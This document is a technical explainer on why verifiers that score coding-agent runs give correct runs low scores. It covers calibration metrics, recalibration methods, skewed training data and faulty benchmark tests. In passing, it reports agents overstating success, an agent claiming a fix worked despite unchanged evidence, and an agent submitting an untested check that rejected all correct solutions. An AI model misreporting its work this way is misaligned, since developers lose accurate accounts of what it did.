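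### Low error with little information

Agents tend to be overconfident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration of the approaches the paper tested.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) reports a real case close to the invented verifier that gave every run 0.6. The paper tested several ways to estimate success for small coding agents working on Bash, SQL and Python tasks. One method used the probabilities the agent's model gave its own tokens, recalibrated against known outcomes. For one model's Python runs, this method had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUC of 0.520, barely above chance.

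The recalibrated token probabilities contained almost no information beyond that agent's overall success rate, which was 35.6% on the Python tasks. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome, was 0.230. Giving every run a score of 0.356 would produce a Brier score of 0.356 × 0.644, or 0.229.

Mammen and colleagues got better results with a simple classifier that uses the model's internal state at the point where it chooses each action. Its AUC was 0.784 and its Brier score was 0.179, though its ECE was worse, at 0.040. They also tested the method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which tracks token probabilities through the whole run rather than only the last action. On the same runs, it had an AUC of 0.645 and an ECE of 0.038. The least informative of the three methods had the best ECE, so comparing them by ECE alone would be misleading.

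### Recalibrating a score

A developer with a set of scored runs and their outcomes can fit a function that converts each score into a better estimate of the probability. Temperature scaling does this with one number, T. For a verifier that answers YES or NO, the new score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(l_yes − l_no) ÷ T))

A difference of 0.84 between the two logarithms gives a score of 0.70 when the temperature T is 1, 0.60 when T is 2 and 0.84 when T is 0.5, so a larger T moves scores closer to 0.5. The developer chooses the T that minimizes an error such as the Brier score. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that temperature scaling preserves the ranking of the scores. It also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a verifier whose scores are all too low. Platt scaling also adds a constant inside the exponential,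 which can raise or lower all the scores to correct for a change in base rate.

The only constraint isotonic regression puts on the function is that a higher old score can't get a lower new one. It goes through the runs in order of score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher-scoring group has the lower success rate. It puts the ten invented runs from the first section into four groups.

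| Old scores | Outcomes in the same order | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.26 | incorrect, incorrect | 0 |
| 0.34, 0.44 | correct, incorrect | 0.50 |
| 0.56, 0.82, 0.86, 0.88 | correct, correct, correct, incorrect | 0.75 |
| 0.90, 0.94 | correct, correct | 1 |

The ECE on these runs is now zero, but ten runs are far too few to show that the scores are calibrated. Two successes don't justify treating every future run above 0.90 as certain to succeed. Temperature scaling doesn't change AUC, and neither does Platt scaling as long as it keeps the scores in the same order. Isotonic regression can change AUC slightly because it creates ties. Here it raises AUC from 0.79 to 0.88, but only because it was fitted and tested on the same ten runs.

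With more data, recalibration gives a moderate improvement. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier whose score is the share of an answer's checked claims that pass. On 484 answers not used for fitting, its expected calibration error was 0.111 before recalibration, 0.060 with Platt scaling and 0.088 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression is the more flexible method and may have fitted some of the noise in the data.

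Recalibrating a score can't add information that the score lacks. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) tests models that predict which of two candidate machine-learning programs will do better. One model, Kev-9B, had an average confidence of 0.89 but was right only 54.5% of the time. Temperature scaling corrected its expected calibration error of 0.345 but didn't change its accuracy. Even among the 22.7% of predictions in which it was most confident, only 63.5% were correct.

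Recalibration also can't identify a correct run that scores low because its approach is unusual. Suppose 100 runs score 0.2 and 50 of them are correct. Recalibration can move all 100 to 0.5, which gives a developer less reason to dismiss them as likely failures, but the correct and incorrect runs still have the same score.

A function fitted on one task may also fail on others. In tests of an agent that assigns probabilities to possible answers, *BALAR* (2026) found that every fitted temperature was above 1 on one dataset and below 1 on another. A temperature fitted on either dataset would have made calibration worse on the other.

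Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested whether reward models' scores for partial solutions in mathematics match the true chance of success. To estimate that chance, they had a language model finish each partial solution eight times and counted the correct answers. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a leading reward model's expected calibration error ranged from 0.098 to 0.279, depending on which language model wrote the solutions. On harder problems from the AIME competition, it ranged from 0.236 to 0.508. Most of the errors were overestimates.

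The reward model's input doesn't identify the language model that will finish the solution, so the score is the same whether a strong or a weak one takes over. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can't add that information, and they typically failed to calibrate scores on the AIME problems after being fitted on easier ones. Park and colleagues instead retrained part of the reward model on the measured success rates, which allowed corrections to depend on the problem and the step. On AIME, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell to between 0.004 and 0.098. The lowest figure came from a language model that solved 0.4% of the problems, for which always predicting failure would have done about as well.

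They then used the estimates to decide how many attempts to make at each problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up

If each attempt independently has probability p of being correct, a 99% chance of at least one correct answer takes 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. Before retraining, the reward model's scores were so high that the system made only about one attempt per problem on MATH500, and the weakest language model got 22.8% right. With a cautious estimate from the retrained reward model, the system made about 41 attempts per problem and got 46.2% right, close to the 47.6% it reached with a fixed 64 attempts. Park and colleagues didn't test coding agents, but a developer who uses scores to decide whether to make another attempt faces the same risk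 of stopping too early.

A developer who uses a single threshold may not need good calibration across the full range of scores. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a tool-use agent revises its code until a verifier scores it 10 out of 10, so only the reliability of that top score matters. With a small model as the verifier, the overall expected calibration error was 0.165, but 87% of the candidates that reached 10 were ready to run. This result depended on the revision process as well as the verifier. When the same verifier scored independent candidates that hadn't been revised, its AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.700.

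## Why correct runs receive low scores

Even a well-calibrated verifier gives some correct runs low scores. If it scores 100 runs at 0.2, about 20 of them should be correct. Other low scores have causes that a developer can look for and sometimes remove, such as an unbalanced training set, a limit on how much of a run the verifier can read, or a faulty test. Researchers have measured some of these causes directly, while others are inferred from related results and one follows from arithmetic.

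### The mix of runs in the training data

Shum and colleagues trained several verifiers on the same number of runs but varied the ratio of correct to incorrect ones. They tested the verifiers on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Correct to incorrect runs in training | AUC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUC, Max | ECE, Max | Success rate, best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
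| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

On Max's runs, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8 lowered the AUC by only 0.017 and the success rate after selection by only 0.4 points, but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.121 to 0.541.

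Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect that the scores were too low, as it did for Pan and colleagues' verifier. The table is consistent with this but doesn't show it, and Shum and colleagues don't give this explanation.

Suppose a run has features that are four times as common in correct runs as in incorrect ones. In a training set with one correct run for every eight incorrect ones, the odds that such a run is correct are 4 × 1/8, or 1 to 2, and a verifier that has learned these odds will score it 0.33. About 67% of Max's runs succeed, so the odds before considering the features are about 2 to 1. The features raise them to about 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

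The general rule is:

true odds = [score ÷ (1 − score)] × (odds among the new runs ÷ odds in the training set)

In this example the last factor is 2.03 ÷ 0.125, or about 16, so a run that scores 0.5 has a 94% chance of being correct. Failure is more likely than success only when the score is below about 0.06. A developer who rejected every run that scored under 0.5 would discard many that had very probably succeeded.

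The table allows a rough check of how much the training ratio explains. A verifier that couldn't distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones would give every run the same score, the share of correct runs in its training set, which is 0.67 at 2:1 and 0.11 at 1:8. On Max's runs, its ECE for the five ratios would be 0.00, 0.17, 0.34, 0.47 and 0.56. The measured values are 0.12, 0.16, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.54, which rise similarly except for a dip at 1:4. Flash's runs fit less well. About half of them succeed, so training at 1:1 should have given the best calibration, but training at 2:1 did better. The ratio therefore probably explains much of the miscalibration, but not all of it.

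Skewed training sets are common because failed runs are easier to collect. Shum and colleagues stopped at 2:1 because they had too few correct runs to go further. A developer who knows both sets of odds can easily correct the resulting scores. Multiplying the odds by 16 is the same as adding 2.8 to their natural logarithm, and the constant in Platt scaling can make that correction.

### Agents the verifier hasn't seen

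A verifier learns from runs by particular agents and may treat those agents' habits as signs of success. Wang and colleagues tested their critics on SWE-bench Verified runs by agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made four attempts per task. They kept the tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, and compared the attempt each critic scored highest with one chosen at random. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

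| Critic's training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both models, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark outcomes | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Benchmark and real-use outcomes | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| The same outcomes and the 24 features | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

The critic in the second row improved selection by 7.0 points on Sonnet's runs but did 8.1 points worse than chance on Opus's. On Opus's runs, it too often scored a failed attempt above every correct attempt at the same task. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to cues that accompany success for one model but not the other, but this explanation is an inference. The sample is also fairly small. At most 148 tasks had both correct and failed attempts, so 8.1 points amounts to no more than 12 tasks.

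Training the critic to predict the behavioural features as well as benchmark outcomes made it more consistent. It gained 15.9 points on the combined runs, much more than on either model's runs alone. Part of the difference may come from giving higher scores to runs from whichever model succeeds more often, which can help only when both models' runs are pooled. The critic trained only on benchmark outcomes may have done the opposite, giving the better model's runs lower scores as a group.

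Shum and colleagues found a less regular effect when they compared verifiers trained on the tested agent's own runs with verifiers trained on runs by Claude Sonnet 4. For Max, training on Max's runs gave an ECE of 0.067 and training on Claude's gave 0.145, with almost identical AUCs. For Flash, training on Claude's runs gave better calibration, with an ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.148. Training on a mixture gave the highest AUC for both agents.

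Nebius also tested its critics on runs by unfamiliar models using different tools. Its older regression critic still chose better than chance, and the reasoning critics trained to avoid false acceptances did better still. A prompted but untrained reasoning model did no better than chance on the stronger agent's runs. An unfamiliar agent therefore doesn't always make a verifier's scores worse, but it is a reason to test the verifier again.

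### Training that punishes false acceptance

Some developers deliberately make a verifier strict. Nebius penalised false acceptances in training because its untrained critic accepted too many failed runs, most of which looked plausible. When a developer picks one run out of many, a single failed run with a high score can lead to the wrong choice.

The new rewards increased the critics' precision but also made them reject more correct runs. On some tasks, the strict critic gave every attempt a score of zero, including a correct one that a more lenient critic identified. Even so, in a test with ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, a critic trained with these rewards was better overall at selecting attempts than one trained with balanced rewards.

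One of those low scores went to a fix for Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from source code. A Python module can include a list called `__all__` that names its public contents. Sphinx ignored an empty list and documented everything in the module, when it should have documented nothing.

Sphinx's maintainers fixed this by changing one condition in a method that deals only with modules, so that it no longer treats an empty list as a missing one. The agent instead changed a method that Sphinx also uses for classes. Its patch returns no members for any object that has an empty `__all__`. The patch resolved the issue, but the strict critic scored it zero.

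According to the strict critic's written analysis, the patch was too broad because it would also remove the documentation of a class with an empty `__all__`, so the fix belonged in the code for modules. The lenient critic accepted the patch, partly because the agent reported that it worked. It did so even though it had detected that a file the agent printed as evidence looked the same before and after the change.

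The strict critic's objection about generality was partly correct. Classes rarely have an `__all__`, as its analysis states, but the patch has two other side effects. If a user asks Sphinx to document one named function from a module whose `__all__` is empty, the agent's patch returns nothing, whereas the maintainers' change affects only requests for all of a module's members. The critic's analysis covered the single-function case but dismissed it. A module that sets `__all__` to None would also lose its documentation under the agent's patch. The analysis covered this case too, but wrongly stated that `not None` is false.

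The critic's prompt defined BAD as failing to resolve the issue, and the patch did resolve it. A human reviewer could still reasonably have sent the patch back, so the score of zero makes more sense as a code review than as a prediction of whether the tests would pass. One example can't show how often strict critics have good reasons for rejecting runs that resolved the issue.

Another case from Nebius shows why a critic can't catch every faulty run without rejecting more correct ones. On a Django task, the agent changed a function's signature and tested it successfully, but missed a wrapper in another file that needed the same change. The agent had never searched for the wrapper, so it didn't appear in the record of the run. The critic could have caught the mistake only by rejecting any run in which the agent hadn't searched the whole project. Nebius expected this rule to reject most correct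 runs too.

### Long runs

A verifier can't score a run that doesn't fit into its context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Shum and colleagues measured how many runs a verifier could score with different window sizes.

| Context window, tokens | Runs that got a score | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
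| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A verifier with a 32,000-token window gave no score to seven runs in eight. A correct run without a score can't be chosen in best-of-N selection, and it also fails every threshold if the developer's software records a missing score as zero. This mainly affects hard tasks, which tend to need the longest runs.

The share of runs without a score is measured directly, but the cause of the gains in selection is less certain. Doubling the window from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens made only another 0.5% of runs scorable, yet the success rate rose by 1.4 points, so scoring runs that had been too long probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

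The OpenHands critic truncates long runs to fit its input limit, which can remove the user's request. Without the request, a correct run might look aimless and score low, but this is a guess about how truncation affects the score.

Length may also lower a score even when the whole run fits in the verifier's input. In Hathidara's experiments, run length helped predict success. A verifier trained on outcomes could learn the same association, which would be useful on average but would lower the scores of correct runs that took a long time because the problem was hard. No measurement here separates this effect from the others.

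Multiplying step scores penalises length as well: ten steps at 0.9 each give a run only 0.35.

Multiplying step scores underestimates the chance of success for an agent that can recover from its mistakes. Suppose each of ten steps has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the agent later repairs 80% of its mistakes. Each step then has a 2% chance of leaving an unrepaired mistake, so the run succeeds with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Multiplying the original step scores gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

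This follows from arithmetic alone, but it affects only systems that multiply step scores. Most of the coding verifiers described so far score a whole run at once.

### What the agent writes and how it gets there

A trajectory usually contains the agent's comments on its work as well as its actions. A confident comment may raise the score without making the patch correct.

*R2E-Gym* (2025), a paper on training coding agents, examined this in a verifier that answers YES or NO. It varied the role of the final patch in the verifier's input and found that the verifier relied more on other cues, such as the agent's thoughts. It also looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when computing the next token. In a failed run on a SymPy task that the verifier accepted, the two passages with the highest attention both came from the agent's thoughts.

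High attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage decided the score. The SymPy example is also a false acceptance, so the opposite error, a low score for a correct run, is an inference. Suppose two agents submit the same correct patch, but one writes that the fix is complete and the other writes that it isn't sure this is the right file. If the verifier relies on such comments, it will give the cautious agent a lower score.

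A correct run can also receive a low score because the agent worked clumsily. On two coding benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found that runs with too little testing, debugging or analysis succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than runs without those faults, so a verifier has good reason to take the faults into account. But if success falls from 70% to 50% when an agent tests too little, half of the runs with that fault are still correct. A calibrated verifier with no other information would give every run with that fault a score of 0.5, including the correct ones.

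Terminal agents show a similar pattern. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success from an agent's behaviour over several turns, such as whether it explored the environment first or checked its results. These features gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with about 0.55 for the presence of individual skills, such as using a particular tool. An AUC of 0.74 still means that in about a quarter of pairs of one correct and one failed run, the failed run ranks higher because it looks more methodical. The result concerns features of the run, so applying it to a learned verifier's scores is again an inference.

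### Tests that reject correct patches

Some correct runs fail because the test is faulty, and a verifier trained to predict test results may learn to give such runs low scores.

In 2024, OpenAI described an example from the original SWE-bench. A user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. One natural fix is to make the setting work. The hidden test instead requires a warning that the setting is unused and will be removed, in the exact words the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

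OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each. For 61.1% of the tasks, at least one reviewer saw a serious risk that the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI counted a task after a single objection because it wanted to be strict, which makes this figure high. It built SWE-bench Verified from tasks without such objections.

Some faulty tests still remained. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 tasks because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 59.4% of the audited tasks, including 35.5% whose tests demanded particular implementation details and 18.8% whose tests checked for behaviour the task description didn't mention.

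In one task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests start. In another task, from SymPy, the description covers one bug but the tests also check fixes for two others, so an agent can fix everything the user reported and still fail.

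The 138 tasks were the ones a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports similar flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. A review by AI agents and researchers marked 200 of its 731 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation. However, some of the flaws let incorrect solutions pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was that the tests covered too little. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes another audit, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

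These audits measured faults in tests, and the effect of those faults on a verifier's scores is a fairly direct inference. Suppose 100 training runs fix a bug correctly, but the test accepts only the ten that use a certain function name. If the verifier doesn't learn which name the test requires, the most accurate score it can give each run is 0.1. If it does learn the name, it will give the 90 runs that use other names a score close to zero. In both cases, its scores predict the test results well.

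Cleaning the data removes only some of these tasks. Shum and colleagues dropped tasks that no agent had solved, but an unfair task stays in if one agent guesses or remembers the required name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks classed as almost impossible in the audit. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the Django version that introduced it.

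Faulty labels also distort how a verifier is measured. If the verifier gives a high score to a correct patch that fails an unfair test, the benchmark counts that as a false acceptance. A verifier that is better than the tests at recognising correct work can therefore look worse calibrated than it is.

Synthetic training tasks have faults too. Yao and colleagues used an automatic review to check TMax, a large collection of terminal tasks, and found at least one fault, such as a weak test or a mismatched task description, in more than 60% of them. The review didn't run the tasks, and it may have missed some faults and reported others that weren't there. Weak tests also tend to accept bad work, so the 60% figure is little help in estimating how often correct runs fail.

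### Checks written by agents

A developer who has no test for a task can ask an agent to write one. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in *VerifierBench*, using 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. For each task, they gave an agent the instructions and environment needed to solve it, and asked the agent to write a program that returns PASS or FAIL for any solution. They ran the programs on 1,566 correct and 3,427 incorrect solutions that the agent hadn't seen. The correct ones included valid alternatives to the benchmarks' reference solutions.

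Averaged over tasks, the programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of incorrect ones, depending on which of 19 models wrote the programs. Every model's programs were less accurate on correct solutions than on incorrect ones. Acceptance of correct solutions averaged 79.2% on tasks that required only a check of function calls, 40.2% on code changes, and 27.7% on tasks that depended on the agent's interactions or the final state of an environment.

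In detailed records for nine models, 88–96% of the rejections of correct work came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program rejects every bad solution too, so a developer who tests it only on bad solutions won't notice the fault.

One task required an agent to submit a credit card application and record why an account was closing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check solutions against a list of permitted operations, but the list omitted a read-only lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. The program treated the lookup as an unsupported change and rejected all nine correct solutions. Astra had tried to test the program on a solution of its own, which didn't use the lookup, but the test didn't run because Astra had used up its allowance of test executions. It then submitted the program without ever having seen it accept a solution.

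Yin and colleagues traced the rejections by 16 of Astra's programs to requirements that weren't in the tasks. One program counted office products using a keyword list that left out headphones. Astra had tested eight of the programs only on solutions that already met the invented requirement. No correct solution had passed in testing for the other eight. Yin and colleagues picked these programs to explain failures they had already seen, so the sample doesn't show how common each mistake is. Having Astra reason for longer changed its overall results very little.

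The percentages describe these programs, which are executable checks, not the scores of learned verifiers. The programs can affect those scores if a developer uses them to label training runs. A verifier trained on labels from a program that rejected every solution to a task would learn to give all solutions to that task a low score.

Checks that benchmark designers prepare more carefully can also reject correct work. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built hidden tests for 23 tasks in which agents repair old software or write engineering programs from a specification. They found 28 defects in the tests, of which 24 made the tests reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. They had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

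The way they found the defects may exaggerate the imbalance. People are more likely to investigate a strong model's failure than an undeserved pass. VerifierBench is better evidence on this point because Yin and colleagues prepared correct and incorrect solutions in advance and ran the programs on both.

Some of the tests would have failed an agent that followed the instructions correctly. Liu and colleagues solved each numerical problem with the method the task prescribed and measured the remaining error. In four cases, the error was larger than the test allowed.

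Comparing failed attempts revealed other defects. Three models had produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement between models doesn't prove the reference wrong, though. In another case, four programs agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The software that generated the problem had repaired a self-crossing shape before measuring it, but the grading software had not.

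## What a low score is evidence of

A developer may want to know what share of low-scoring runs are flawed, and what share of the agent's correct runs score low. Even with a perfectly calibrated verifier, neither share can be worked out from the other alone.

### Flawed runs among the rejected, rejected runs among the correct

Suppose a calibrated verifier scores every run either 0.2 or 0.9, and the developer rejects runs that score below 0.3. The table shows two sets of 1,000 runs, which might come from the same agent on easier and harder tasks.

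| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scoring 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| of which correct | 80 | 160 |
| Runs scoring 0.9 | 600 | 200 |
| of which correct | 540 | 180 |
| Share of rejected runs that are flawed | 320/400 = 80% | 640/800 = 80% |
| Share of correct runs that are rejected | 80/620 = 13% | 160/340 = 47% |

Calibration guarantees the 80%, but it doesn't limit the false rejection rate in the last row. That rate more than triples on the harder tasks, even though the verifier is equally well calibrated on them. *E-valuator* (2025) presents a method for flagging failing runs that aims to control this rate, which it calls the false alarm rate.

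The two shares also differ in real data. *ARE* (2025), a paper on simulated environments for tool-using agents, tested a simple verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs. The verifier was Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, prompted with the agent's actions and the criteria for success. It accepted 83% of the correct runs, so its false rejection rate was 17%. Only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct, and it agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. These figures imply that about 31% of all the runs were correct and that about 90% of the rejected runs had failed, so this verifier's rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances.

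### When a low score points to a flaw

A low score is evidence of a flaw only if incorrect runs get low scores more often than correct runs do. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = share of incorrect runs below the threshold ÷ share of correct runs below the threshold

By Bayes' rule, it converts the odds of a flaw before seeing the score into the odds afterwards:

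odds that a rejected run is flawed = (incorrect runs ÷ correct runs) × likelihood ratio

On the easier tasks above, 84% of incorrect runs and 13% of correct ones score 0.2, so an incorrect run is 6.5 times as likely to get that score. A low score there raises the probability that a run is incorrect from 38% to 80%. On the harder tasks the ratio is only 2.1, and the probability rises from 66% to the same 80%. The probability on the harder tasks is high mostly because the agent often fails them, which the developer knew before scoring any runs.

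A rejected run is more likely flawed than correct only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the agent's odds of success. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, those odds are 4 to 1, so the ratio must be above 4. The verifier in *ARE* had a ratio of about 4. If its error rates stayed the same on this agent's runs, about half of its rejections would be right, compared with 90% in the test.

The ratio describes all runs below the threshold as a group, but a run scoring just under the threshold usually gives less reason for suspicion than one scoring near zero.

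AUC doesn't measure this ratio, because it averages over every pair of correct and incorrect runs, including pairs in which both scores are high. Two invented verifiers illustrate the problem. Verifier C gives a score of 0.1 to 30% of the incorrect runs and 0.6 to all the others. Verifier D gives 0.9 to 30% of the correct runs and 0.4 to all the others. Each orders 30% of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest, so both have an AUC of 0.65. A score of 0.1 from C proves that a run is flawed. A score of 0.4 from D is only weak evidence of a flaw, because all the incorrect runs get it and so do 70% of the correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect runs, it raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to 59%.

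Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, tested two small models that resemble C as verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by having them look for errors in solutions to olympiad problems. The models found fault with only 12.5% and 8.8% of the wrong solutions, but 95.8% and 97.4% of the solutions they rejected were wrong. These figures and the error rates among accepted solutions give likelihood ratios for a rejection of about 23 and 43. Treated as scores of 0 and 1, the same verdicts have an AUC of about 0.55. A developer who compared verifiers by AUC would discard these two as nearly useless, although their rejections are strong evidence. The test used mathematical answers, and a rejection of a long agent run may be less reliable.

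### Low scores in published results

A reliability diagram, which plots the success rate in each bin of scores, can show the same information for coding agents. Shum and colleagues drew these diagrams for verifiers A and B and summarised them by expected calibration error (ECE). ECE can be low even when the lowest bin is poorly calibrated, if few runs fall in that bin. SWE-RM's ECE on Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs was 0.047. Suppose 5% of those runs had an average score of 0.05 and half of them were correct. That bin would add only 0.0225 to the ECE, less than half of the total, but a developer who believed the scores would expect only one in twenty of the runs in that bin to be correct.

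Shum and colleagues also plotted individual scores for 32 runs on each of eight randomly chosen tasks. The plots show B's low scores for resolved runs, but eight tasks are too few to estimate how often either verifier would reject a correct run.

The precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for the OpenHands critic allow a rough estimate of what a rejection shows. On real segments, where success means that the code survived, the critic accepted 87% of the successful segments, and 60% of the segments it accepted had succeeded. About 54% of all segments succeeded. Roughly two-thirds of the rejected segments had therefore failed, compared with 46% of all segments, and the critic was about 2.5 times as likely to reject a failed segment as a successful one (the likelihood ratio). A rejection from this critic is a reason to look at the work again, but it does not establish that the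 work failed.

These figures don't show why particular correct runs scored low. Finding out would require people to read the runs, which no published study of coding agents appears to have done systematically. The Sphinx patch that Nebius discussed is a single case.

The closest study is *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), in which at least two annotators judged each of 106 runs by a web-browsing agent. The annotators first decided alone whether each run had succeeded. They then read the verdict and reasoning of a verifier that checks screenshots against a list of criteria, and could change their minds.

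Annotators changed 34 judgments, about 17%, and 31 of those went from success to failure. In one task, a user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, so an annotator first counted the run as a success, but the verifier had identified a cheaper car in the filtered results. In another task, the agent found the names of the maps the user had asked for but didn't include them in its answer.

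The verifier's false rejection rate, measured against the annotators' judgments, fell from 0.62 to 0.35 after they saw its reasoning and revised their labels. By their own revised judgment, many of the apparent false rejections were the annotators' mistakes. Some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, although one described going back to the screenshots to check. Even with the revised labels, the verifier rejected more than a third of the successful runs. Low-scoring coding runs labelled "correct" might be a similar mixture of hidden faults and good work, but the proportions could be quite different where tests supply the labels.

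### Visible signs of failure

Without such a study, a developer can still study what failed runs tend to look like. Wang and colleagues compared the success rates of runs in which o3 had marked a behavioural feature and runs in which it hadn't. The table gives the differences in percentage points for six features. SWE-Gym is the collection of coding tasks that Pan and colleagues built for training.

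| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| Insufficient analysis | −15 | −15 | −4 |
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Same failed action repeated | −20 | −19 | +6 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the first four effects on benchmarks as 15 to 21 points, although the figure for testing on SWE-Gym is 14. In real use, they could distinguish only one of those four effects from chance, that of insufficient analysis. Repeating a failed action was associated with slightly more success there. They attribute the weaker pattern to noisy outcomes and the difficulty of assigning credit across a long conversation. For example, an agent can leave a function unfinished in one segment and complete it in the next, and the code from both may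 survive.

In real use, the clearest sign of failure was a later request from the user to remove or undo the work. Success was 13 points lower when users made such a request. A verifier that scores a run as soon as it ends can't use this sign.

About 69% of the SWE-bench runs in this analysis passed their tests, so a drop of 21 points means about half of the runs marked as incomplete still passed. The mark has a likelihood ratio of a little over 2, so by itself it roughly doubles the odds of failure.

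Such a sign may also reflect the difficulty of the task or the agent's habits instead of a mistake in the run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents were compared on the same task, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed ones. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that had both.

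Agents take more steps on hard tasks, where they also fail more often, so long runs can be associated with failure across tasks. On any one task, however, the agents that succeed tend to be more thorough, so giving long runs lower scores could favour a failed attempt over a successful one.

How much an agent tests its work partly reflects its habits. Agents that spent more of their steps on validation generally solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.50 across the 19 agents. But one agent, Trae with the Doubao model, solved about 78% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. A verifier that treated missing tests as a sign of failure would give lower scores to nearly all of this agent's runs, even though most were correct.

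Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents hardly changed their approach to suit the complexity of the task. An agent that edits code at its first step tends to do so on both simple and complex tasks. Agents that edited early tended to succeed less often than other agents, so early editing helps to identify a weak agent, but it may be of little use for telling that agent's good runs from its bad ones.

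### Doubt and refutation

The same low score can mean that there is reason to doubt a patch, such as a missing test, or that the patch has been shown to be wrong, for example because it crashes on an input the task requires it to handle.

Xu and colleagues base their argument on necessary conditions, which every correct solution satisfies. If a check tests such a condition accurately, no correct run can fail it, so the likelihood ratio is infinite and one failure is enough to reject a run, whatever the agent's record. Their examples are the public input-output tests of programming problems and the explicit constraints of logic puzzles.

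Passing public tests proves much less than failing them. In one set of measurements, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed were still wrong, depending on the benchmark and the model.

There is "no structural protection" against a language model rejecting a valid solution, such as one that takes a correct but unfamiliar approach. The 96–97% accuracy of rejections on olympiad problems comes from two models on one benchmark, so a developer would need to measure it again for another task.

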